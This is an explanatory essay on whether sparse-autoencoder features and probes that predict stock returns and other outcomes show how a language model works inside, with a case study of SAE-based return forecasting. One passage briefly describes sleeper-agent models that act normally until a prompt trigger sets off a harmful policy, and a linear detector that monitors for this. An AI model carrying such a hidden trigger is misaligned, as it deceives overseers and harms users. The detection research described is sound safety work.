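# Does real-world predictive success show that interpretability features reflect a model's internals?

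## Features, predictions and what counts as a model's internals

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Much recent work concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A common method splits the numbers inside a model into features, units that people can give a meaning, such as "legal dispute" or "French text". Some features predict things outside the model, such as stock returns, medical diagnoses and the labels that human readers give to a document. People may take this success as evidence that the features are working parts of the model, but it may show only that the text contained the information and that many other summaries of the text would have kept it.

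Suppose a language model processes a newswire report that a retailer has filed for bankruptcy. A feature that researchers have labelled "bankruptcy" becomes strongly active, and the retailer's share price falls. If this happens often enough over several thousand reports, the feature is a good predictor of falling prices.

### Activations and probes

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as the token's initial encoding, and each layer adds its output to the numbers already there. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list is 2,304 numbers long.

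A single entry in the list of activations often responds to several unrelated concepts, so it is unlikely that any entry stands for bankruptcy alone. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries that can be present more or less strongly. A feature is one unit of a decomposition of activations, usually a direction with a strength on each input, to which people attach a meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a feature to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. The weaker definition is more useful here because the stronger one settles by definition whether the model uses its features.

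A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. In its linear form it is

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $g$ either leaves the result alone (for a regression) or turns it into probabilities (for a classifier). To build a bankruptcy probe, one would run labelled news reports through the model, store the activations, fit $W$ and $b$ on some of the reports and test on the rest. If the probe does well on the rest, the property is decodable from the activations.

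Predictive success is often measured with AUROC or R². AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, while 0.9 would mean that a bankruptcy report outscored an ordinary report nine times in ten. R² is the fraction of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so an R² of 0.02 for stock returns would leave 98% of the variation unexplained.

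### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Someone who trains a probe must already have a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of features of which few are active at once. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the matching directions $d_j$ in proportion to those strengths:

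$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together so as to make the following quantity small, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but small adjustments don't change that count, so gradient descent, which works by small adjustments, couldn't use it. Designers usually fix each direction's length at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making anything sparser. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest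 strengths.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream. One SAE, with about 160 features active per token, reached an explained variance of 0.85. Explained variance has the same form as R², but it measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, so a high value doesn't show whether the features predict real-world outcomes such as share prices.

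According to Korznikov and colleagues, the method assumes that training for accurate and sparse reconstruction will align the learned directions with the features the model really has. This is an assumption because the training formula contains only $x$, its reconstruction and the strengths, with no term for the model's later layers or its output.

Training produces a numbered list of directions without names. Researchers usually name them from examples. For each feature, Korznikov and colleagues gathered up to fifteen of the passages that activated it most and had a language model write a short description. A second copy of the model was given the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, started with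 the labels because the usual procedure gave them too many about recipes and sport. They chose 46 economic topics, including "Financial Distress", had a language model write texts on each, and assigned features to the topic whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively. That left 7,278 of the 131,072 features.

Either way, a label summarises the inputs on which a feature is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that even an accurate description cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when someone turns the feature up or down. The label "bankruptcy" is already a small predictive result about which text activates the feature, but it doesn't show what the rest of the model does with that feature.

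### Two paths from one event

The retailer's bankruptcy leads to a news report, which causes activations in the model that produce a strong "bankruptcy" feature. The bankruptcy also lowers the share price, because shareholders are paid last from whatever the company still owns. The report may help move the price too, because traders read it. In that case, the causal paths to the feature and the price split at the report instead of at the bankruptcy. Either way, the feature and the price are correlated because they have a common cause.

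Neither path includes the model's output. If the researchers deleted every layer above the point where they collected the activations, the model could no longer produce text, but the feature would predict the price exactly as well as before, unless traders were acting on this particular model's answers. The return-prediction exercise that Chen and colleagues report has the same structure, because a separate logistic regression takes the features and makes the forecast.

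### Three claims that one result may seem to support

The most modest conclusion is that the information is present in the activations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call this the least restrictive notion of representation, on which any internal state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The bankruptcy result supports this conclusion, and it supports a slightly stronger one if the predictor is linear, because information that a linear probe can extract is in a format that later stages could readily use. Signals leaving the retina, by contrast, contain the identity of the object in view, but in a tangled form that needs much further processing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) partly supports this stronger conclusion. It says that later layers may be unable to use decodable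 information, but that success with a carefully chosen probe is a reason to think they can.

Even the claim that a feature is present in a model is vaguer than it looks, because correlation does not determine what the feature represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that could equally well be described as responding to an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. The "bankruptcy" feature could likewise be responding to insolvency, legal language about creditors or gloomy business news in general, all of which correlate with falling prices.

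A stronger conclusion is that the SAE has found a faithful decomposition, a set of features that match the units the model itself uses to represent and compute. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that an ideal set of units would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They give evidence that SAEs fall short. Some features from a larger SAE improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. When they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

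The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but a larger SAE can be sparser by learning all nine combinations, because "blue square" then needs one active feature instead of two. Similarly, one dictionary for news stories might contain "bankruptcy" and "retail" while another contained "retail bankruptcy" and "airline bankruptcy". Both could predict the fall in price, so a correct forecast would be no reason to call either one the model's own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, as "bankruptcy" and "creditors" nearly might. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a canonical set of units exists, but they still think SAEs may be useful tools.

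The third conclusion is that the model uses the feature to produce its output, so altering the feature changes the output in the way the feature's meaning implies. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides the model at the layer that contains the activations. The part before the division is an encoder, which turns text into activations, and the part after it is a decoder, which turns activations into output. The encoder determines what information the activations contain, and the decoder determines which of that information the model uses. A price forecast involves only the encoder.

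A network can carry information that it does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review cases from brains and machines in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds, from a survey of probing work, that the residual stream is rich and redundant compared with the model's output.

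Harding also requires that a representation be capable of being wrong, a condition with no counterpart in a price forecast. Suppose a report quotes a politician on the "moral bankruptcy" of a rival, and the feature becomes active. In the price regression, this report is just a noisy data point. But if later layers treat the rival as insolvent, the model has misrepresented something, and the feature helps explain the mistake.

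One of these conclusions can be true when another is false. A model might rely heavily on information about bankruptcy even though the SAE's direction for it mixes two directions that the model represents separately. A direction might also match the model's own unit perfectly on a text where that unit has no effect on the model's prediction of the next word.

### Predicting the model instead of the market

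Researchers could instead ask the model whether the retailer's shares will rise or fall, and use the feature to predict its answer. Unlike the share price, which is an outcome outside the model, the answer is the model's own behaviour and is downstream of the activations.

That brings the evidence closer to showing whether the model uses the feature, but doesn't settle the question, since the feature and the answer may both follow from something else in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful policy. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the large difference in activations between the two groups, which made them separable along many directions. That is useful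 for a safety monitor, but it also means that success along one direction was poor evidence that the model was using that direction.

Chen and colleagues also study the model's own forecasts. They gave it newspaper articles, asked whether each would raise or lower some macroeconomic quantity, and restricted the answer to one letter. They used the probabilities of the letters to compute how strongly the model leaned towards "increase". To approximate each feature's contribution to the answer, they multiplied the feature's strength by how sensitive that leaning was to the feature. This analysis works whether or not the answer is right. For example, during the 2008 financial crisis the model forecast a rise in the three-month Treasury bill rate while professional forecasters expected a fall, and the same method can estimate which features contributed to that error. The price regression does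 not use the model's forecasts, so whether they are right or wrong makes no difference to it.

### Validation of the features, or a fact about the data

Some researchers treat external prediction as validation. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that their portfolio results provide "further validation", in response to the specific worry that the model might be too weak for economic work or that the SAE might have damaged it. Their argument answers that worry well. The SAE was trained without data on returns, and the labels came from synthetic texts, so the features could have failed the test. A reconstruction always loses some information, but if the features still predict returns as well as the original activations do, little of what was lost can have mattered for returns. A more ambitious version would add that compact, nameable features which keep working on new data are unlikely to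 be accidents of the method, and probably reflect how the model organises its knowledge. That version would need a separate argument that features which preserve the model's information also match the model's units.

Others use the prediction only to learn about the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to test. A researcher trains an SAE on representations of the texts, selects the features that predict the outcome, and describes them as hypotheses, for example that reports of bankruptcy precede falls in price. Anyone can then label the reports for bankruptcy directly and test the hypothesis. "At this point, the activations are no longer needed," Peng and colleagues write. An unreliable feature does little harm, because the test will expose it. This may be all an economist or an epidemiologist wants,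 in which case it doesn't matter whether the model itself ever used "bankruptcy". Peng and colleagues treat explaining a model's own outputs as a separate task. Their example of that task, a study of how a model plans its rhymes, relied on further experiments that intervened on the model.

The two camps can agree on every number in the bankruptcy case. They disagree about how well the price forecast would have done with features known not to be the model's own, a comparison the case does not include.

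## What prediction can establish in principle

Mathematics can partly determine how well features that are not the model's own could forecast the share price. The answer depends on what information the activations can contain, given that the model computes them from the text, and on how many different sets of features preserve that information.

### Information in the text and information a probe can use

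Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $Y$ is the outcome and $h$ the activations,

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, the average surprise at learning its value, and $H(Y \mid h)$ is the surprise that remains for someone who knows $h$. A trained model computes $h$ from the text $X$ by a fixed rule. The data processing inequality therefore applies:

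$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;X)$$

Anyone who has the text could run the model and obtain $h$, so $h$ can't add information to the text. What the model learned in training, for example that bankruptcy usually leaves shareholders with nothing, doesn't change this, because mutual information assumes a reader who already knows every statistical relationship between reports and prices.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) strengthened the argument for BERT, an early language model. Activations lie in a continuous space and there are only countably many sentences, so two sentences should almost never produce identical activations. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its activations. This makes the two sides of the inequality equal: BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and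 a perfect probe would measure a property of language, not of BERT. A handful of SAE features discard most of the text, so the inequality still applies to them but the equality doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a probe's error gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one.

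Pimentel and colleagues' experiments exposed a difficulty with this view. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT or fastText, a static embedding (a fixed vector for each word that does not change with context). BERT's activations determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's activations can't contain less information than the fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information about the tags was lower for BERT, in Turkish by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the limited training data. The information was present but their probes had failed to extract it, so they recommended that future work define "ease of extraction".

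They knew of one possible definition, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. To someone with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but to anyone else it is almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and measure uncertainty by the best predictor in that class:

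$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with normal errors of fixed size, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is R² multiplied by the variance of $Y$, so the R² of a linear return forecast is a measure of usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when data is processed, for example by decrypting a message or passing an input through the layers of a network.

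Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues directly. Suppose someone gives every sentence its own number. The number has the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's activations do, but it is much less useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing had never been an attempt to estimate mutual information. (Description-length probing, a related approach, counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels.)

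Their method trains one probe on a baseline together with the activations and another on the baseline alone, then subtracts the second probe's performance from the first's. They tried it on ELMo, an older language model, with its static word layer as the baseline. When they compared each layer's probe directly with the baseline's, the advantage in predicting parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With their method it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word alone already supplied.

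The reply shows that probing can teach us something about the network. If a linear predictor does better from the activations than from the words of the report, the network has made some information easier to extract. But the researcher chose the class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, which need not match what the later layers compute.

### Changing coordinates without changing forecasts

Suppose a linear predictor puts weights $w$ on the activations $h$. Now multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $A$, which gives a new set of coordinates $Ah$. The weights $A^{-\top}w$ reproduce the old forecast exactly:

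$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w^{\top}A^{-1}Ah = w\cdot h$$

If the predictor can use any weights on all the coordinates, its best accuracy is the same in every basis, so its success can't be evidence for one basis over another.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) works through a rotation by 45 degrees. To apply it here, let $z_1$ be the strength of "bankruptcy" and $z_2$ the strength of "retail", and replace them with

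$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A predictor that uses both new features does just as well as before, because $(z_1'-z_2')/\sqrt{2}$ is "bankruptcy" again. But if bankruptcy and retail are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and only bankruptcy is related to the price, the R² from $z_1'$ alone is half the R² from $z_1$. A forecast from a single feature is therefore more informative about the basis than a forecast from the whole dictionary.

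An SAE is not a rotation, since its encoder is nonlinear and its dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions. A similar result still holds. The reconstruction is $\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$, so

$$w\cdot\hat{h} = w\cdot b + \sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)$$

If a linear forecast of the price puts weights $w$ on the activations, a linear forecast from the features can approximate it by giving feature $j$ the weight $w\cdot d_j$, where $d_j$ is that feature's direction in the dictionary. The two forecasts differ only by the reconstruction error along $w$. Any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well can therefore produce nearly the same forecast, whatever directions it contains.

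Even a complete record of a model's behaviour can leave the basis of its activations undetermined. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models that give every token the same score on every input. If their final activations span the whole space and their output matrices have full rank, the two sets of activations must be related by an invertible matrix. Such pairs exist because, for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing the activations $\gamma$ with $A^{-\top}\gamma$ and the output matrix $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda A^{\top}$ leaves the product $\Lambda\gamma$ unchanged.

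Lee and Kondor conclude that a good family of probes shouldn't depend on the basis. Their proof covers only the final layer. Earlier layers may apply operations such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and rotating the numbers beforehand changes the result. Those operations might single out a basis, but a price forecast doesn't involve them.

### How sparsity and regularisation choose a basis

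Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the basis either. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that a linear autoencoder's error stays the same if one multiplies the encoder by an invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse. A sparsity penalty can distinguish between bases because the sum of the absolute feature strengths depends on the basis. A report about a bankrupt airline might have strengths (1, 0) for "bankruptcy" and "retail", with a sum of 1. Rotating the features by 45 degrees changes the strengths to about (0.71, −0.71), with an absolute sum of 1.41. A report about a bankrupt retailer might have strengths (1, 1), with a sum of 2, which the same rotation changes to about (1.41, 0), with a sum of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the original features if the two topics usually occur apart and the mixed features if they usually occur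 together. In effect, the researcher assumes that the model's own units are the ones seldom active at the same time.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves what such assumptions can establish for networks that learn to classify inputs generated from hidden variables. If the network has enough dimensions, the best solution recovers the relevant variables only up to linear mixing. The variables can be separated if at most $k$ are active at once and the mixing maps no nonzero combination of $2k$ or fewer to zero. The solution is then unique, because if two different settings with at most $k$ active variables each produced the same activations, their difference would be a nonzero combination of at most $2k$ variables that the mixing maps to zero. The variables can also be separated if activations are non-negative, large activations are penalized, and there are exactly as many neurons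 as variables.

These theorems give good reason to expect SAEs to work when the theorems' conditions hold. However, the hidden variables belong to the process that generated the data. A dictionary that recovered them would contain the right units for describing the world, but these would be the model's units only if the model computed with them.

The form of the sparsity rule matters too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction $v$, and an SAE that may keep $k \ge 2$ features active. Infinitely many such SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, an SAE can replace $v$ with two directions tilted to either side of it, whose sideways parts cancel when both are equally active. If two SAEs tilt in different planes, the active directions of one can be almost perpendicular to those of the other. A penalty on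 total activation strength would favour $v$, because the tilted pair needs more total strength to reach the same point, but a limit of two or more active features allows both solutions equally.

Researchers can also regularise the price regression. A ridge penalty, on the sum of squared weights, is unaffected by rotation, so it can't distinguish "bankruptcy" from the mixed features. It favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, because those need smaller weights. A lasso penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, favours a basis in which few features account for the outcome, but the assumption that few features matter is about the market. If investors reacted only to bankrupt retailers, the lasso would favour a dictionary with a single feature for "retail bankruptcy", whether or not the model had such a unit.

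### How far one success should move an opinion

A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let $F$ be the claim that the features are a faithful decomposition and $S$ the successful forecast. Bayes' theorem in odds form is

$$\frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(\neg F \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(S \mid \neg F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}$$

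The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments* (2018) describes as the weight of evidence.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that the features are faithful, and thinks faithful features would predict successfully with probability 0.9 and unfaithful ones with probability 0.8. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so a successful prediction raises the probability that the features are faithful from 50% to 53%. If unfaithful features would succeed with probability only 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%. On the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, which *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (2020) reproduces, a ratio below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", while 9 counts as substantial evidence. These numbers are only illustrative, but the forecast could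 be equally accurate in both cases.

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a failure would have been more informative than the success, since it would have lowered the probability to 33%. Ten independent successes, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability to 76%, but successes in forecasting ten outcomes from the same reports would raise it less because they aren't independent. If the reports contain the relevant information and the dictionary preserves it, all ten forecasts are likely to succeed for that reason.

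There are good reasons to put the second probability nearer 0.8 than 0.1. If a linear forecast works on the model's activations, it also works on the features of any dictionary that reconstructs those activations well. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) add that even random nonlinear features, if there are enough of them, make almost any smooth quantity linearly predictable. They simulated inputs from two hidden variables and passed them through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

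Predicting the activations from the variables, rather than the reverse, did separate the networks. At a width of 1,024, R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues also propose checking whether the activations' main directions of variation are linear in the variables, and whether a probe still works on inputs of a different style. Low scores count against the idea that the chosen variables dominate the activations, though high scores don't prove it. A language model would struggle to meet this standard, because bankruptcy is one topic among thousands and would account for little of the variation even if the model represented it cleanly.

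Adding a control makes the test stricter: the features must predict returns better than a dictionary known to be unfaithful. This lowers the probability that unfaithful features succeed, but it may also lower the probability for faithful ones. If faithful features succeed with probability 0.5 and unfaithful ones with probability 0.1, success is still much stronger evidence than it was without the control, and it raises a 50% prior that the features are faithful to 83%. A control that halved both of the original probabilities would add nothing, because their ratio would stay the same.

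Each control also excludes only certain rival explanations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations contain the continuation of a path that the model did not choose. A probe can succeed by elimination if the chosen option reveals the answer. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds that shared the chosen option, the remaining options and the activation vectors for those remaining options, and differed only in which unchosen option led onwards. A decoder that uses only the shared parts must give the same answer in both worlds, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. The actual decoder reached 52.1%, which was compatible with chance ($p = 0.18$). A clearly higher score would have excluded decoders limited to the shared parts, but not one that exploited the differences left between the prompts.

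The probability of succeeding by chance can be easy to misjudge. Sion at first set the threshold for getting both worlds right at 25%, the probability of guessing two coin flips correctly. In simulations, decoders whose guesses tended to differ between the two worlds got both right up to half the time without any information, so Sion dropped the threshold before collecting the data.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

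In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that predicted which situations were emotional, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems and distinguishes four kinds of failure.

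Estimation error includes false positives like those in the salmon study, as well as results that depend on the sample or the random seed. Chen and colleagues kept 7,278 labelled features. Testing each one against returns at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about 364 false positives if none had any predictive value. Ordinary statistical corrections deal with this problem. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. This could happen if a model represented a company's debt along a curve and the researchers allowed only straight directions.

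Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the system, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error $D$. An explanation $e$ has the expected error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

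where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the system's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have declared harmless. More data won't help if the questions themselves don't separate the candidates. When several explanations are perfect, dropping questions can only leave more of them standing. Someone who asks only what a linear predictor can extract from the activations has therefore asked very little, as the recoding argument shows.

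The remaining failure is that the measure doesn't match the claim, for example when researchers treat a concept's being decodable as evidence that the network computes it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a less obvious case. Researchers often judge whether an SAE has found a known feature by comparing the learned decoder direction with the true one. But the encoder determines when a feature is active, so a feature with the right direction may almost never fire because its activation is rarely among the $k$ largest.

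The first problem with the bankruptcy forecast is mismatch, because it measures a relationship between reports and prices. Predicting the model's own answer would reduce the mismatch, but many dictionaries could still predict that answer equally well, which is the problem of non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends null models, such as networks with random weights, to address much of the mismatch. For non-identifiability in predictive methods, it recommends narrowing the class of explanations, for instance by preferring simpler ones. That doesn't always leave a single candidate, and when a network has several redundant pathways, it is better to use interventions to ask more varied questions.

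### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something. From their work, Harding draws three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

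A successful probe shows that the information criterion is met, since its low error guarantees a certain amount of mutual information. To test for use, Harding asks whether the system would do worse if someone reduced that information and left the activations otherwise unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes in their place. An intervention must reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, such as a linear probe no larger than it needs to be. Simple probes are therefore worth using, despite Pimentel and colleagues' argument, when they resemble what the rest of the network could do, even if a larger probe would extract more.

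Harding's criteria include misrepresentation so that representations can explain a model's mistakes, as with the report about "moral bankruptcy". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that compares pairs of inputs. If the network represents two different inputs as the same, that may help explain a wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation criterion because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map of Toronto that is accurate only for the highways works for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who reads a perfect map upside down will reliably fail. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, since a map should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. Its own conditions require that the system can exploit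 the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state helps cause that behaviour. On this account, a "bankruptcy" feature should matter across the tasks where bankruptcy is relevant, whereas Harding could say that the model represents bankruptcy for summarising news but not for translation. A price forecast satisfies only the information criterion, which both accounts share.

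### The pragmatist position

Pragmatists hold that an explanation of a network has to support prediction and control, but doesn't have to match the one true algorithm inside it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position, citing the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Nancy Cartwright, and says that the right kind of description depends on one's purpose. Once someone has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is objective.

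Predictive success on new data is the right test for an investor who wants only to forecast returns. It doesn't matter that the features could be recoded, because two dictionaries that forecast equally well are equally good for that purpose. Judging features by prediction also means that a research programme need not depend on a canonical set of units, which Leask and colleagues acknowledge may not exist.

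Using features for something other than prediction requires a different test. Suppose a bank finds that its model rejects applicants whose files mention a relative's bankruptcy, and wants to correct this by turning down the "bankruptcy" feature. Two dictionaries with identical forecasts could give different results, because one may have a feature that mixes "bankruptcy" with "retail", and turning that feature down also changes how the model handles shops. The bank needs to know what happens when it alters the feature, which the price forecast didn't test. A pragmatist therefore has to run much the same interventions for this purpose as someone who believes in a true algorithm.

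Pragmatists also need controls, because a benchmark of usefulness can still produce spurious findings if it has no null model. Suppose an investor's SAE forecasts returns no better than a random dictionary does. The investor still has a working forecast, but could have had it without paying to train the SAE.

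## Studies that predict stock returns and earnings

Chen and colleagues ran a real study very similar to the invented example of the bankrupt retailer. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, they used SAE features to forecast the returns of thousands of American companies from short news alerts. One of the ten features with the most weight in the forecasts was labeled "Financial Distress". They also altered features in the same model and recorded how its answers changed, so the paper contains both a prediction study and an intervention.

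### From news alerts to a portfolio

Chen and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions, and an SAE that Google DeepMind had already published for the model's layer 20. They kept only the 7,278 features with economic labels. The news consisted of 2.1 million Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024, averaging 86 characters each. All appeared between 4 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the stock market's main session is closed.

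At the start of each year, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the previous four years of alerts, so the first forecasts were for 2019. The regression used the feature strengths for an alert to predict whether the company's share price rose over the three days around it. They applied the regression to each new alert, averaged the probabilities for each company and day, and ranked the companies. A simulated portfolio bought the top fifth when the market opened, sold the bottom fifth short (a bet that their prices would fall), and closed both positions at the end of the session. Its return was the difference between the two groups' returns, so movements of the whole market largely cancelled out.

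Investors often judge such a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return divided by how much the return fluctuates. Han and Qu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns*, write the annual version as

$$\mathrm{SR} = \sqrt{A}\;\frac{\bar{p}}{s(p)}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average daily profit, $s(p)$ is its standard deviation and $A$ is the number of trading days in a year, 252 for shares. The general definition first subtracts the return on a riskless investment, which Han and Qu set to zero. A ratio of 5.22 means that the average daily profit is about a third of its typical daily fluctuation. If an investor scaled the portfolio so that its returns fluctuated by 10% a year, it would earn about 52% a year, ignoring trading costs.

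Chen and colleagues compared the features with a dense embedding, the full list of activations at the model's final layer.

| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted by size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| 500 features | 4.50 | 1.90 | 51.38% |
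| All 7,278 features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

They draw two conclusions, both about forecasting. The first is that the labelled features keep the dense embedding's predictive content and improve on it, so interpretability does not make the forecasts worse. The second is that the labels reveal the concepts that make returns predictable.

The accuracies look unimpressive, especially against the base rate. Based on the yearly figures in the paper's appendix, about 48.6% of the alerts from 2019 to 2024 were followed by a positive return in the next session. Always predicting "no rise" would therefore have been right about 51.4% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy of the full set of features. The comparison is rough because the paper averages accuracy over companies and days, not alerts. The portfolio can still make money because it depends on the ranking of companies and trades only the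 top and bottom fifths. If the top fifth tends to do slightly better than the bottom fifth, averaging over many companies preserves that difference while most of the surprises at individual companies cancel out.

Some of the differences between the rows are probably noise. With six years of daily returns, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.4 by the usual approximation, so the table can't show whether ten features perform better or worse than the dense embedding. The gap between 3.67 and 5.22 is probably real. The ratios are also much lower when large companies count for more, so most of the predictability comes from small ones.

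### What the comparison holds fixed

Chen and colleagues compared the features with a dense embedding from the same model and the same alerts, using the same type of regression and the same trading rule for both. But the features came from layer 20 of the model's 42 layers, and the embedding came from the last. A middle layer may contain more accessible information about the news, because the last layer's activations are used directly to predict the next token. The paper doesn't include a dense embedding from layer 20, so readers can't tell how much of the features' advantage comes from the SAE.

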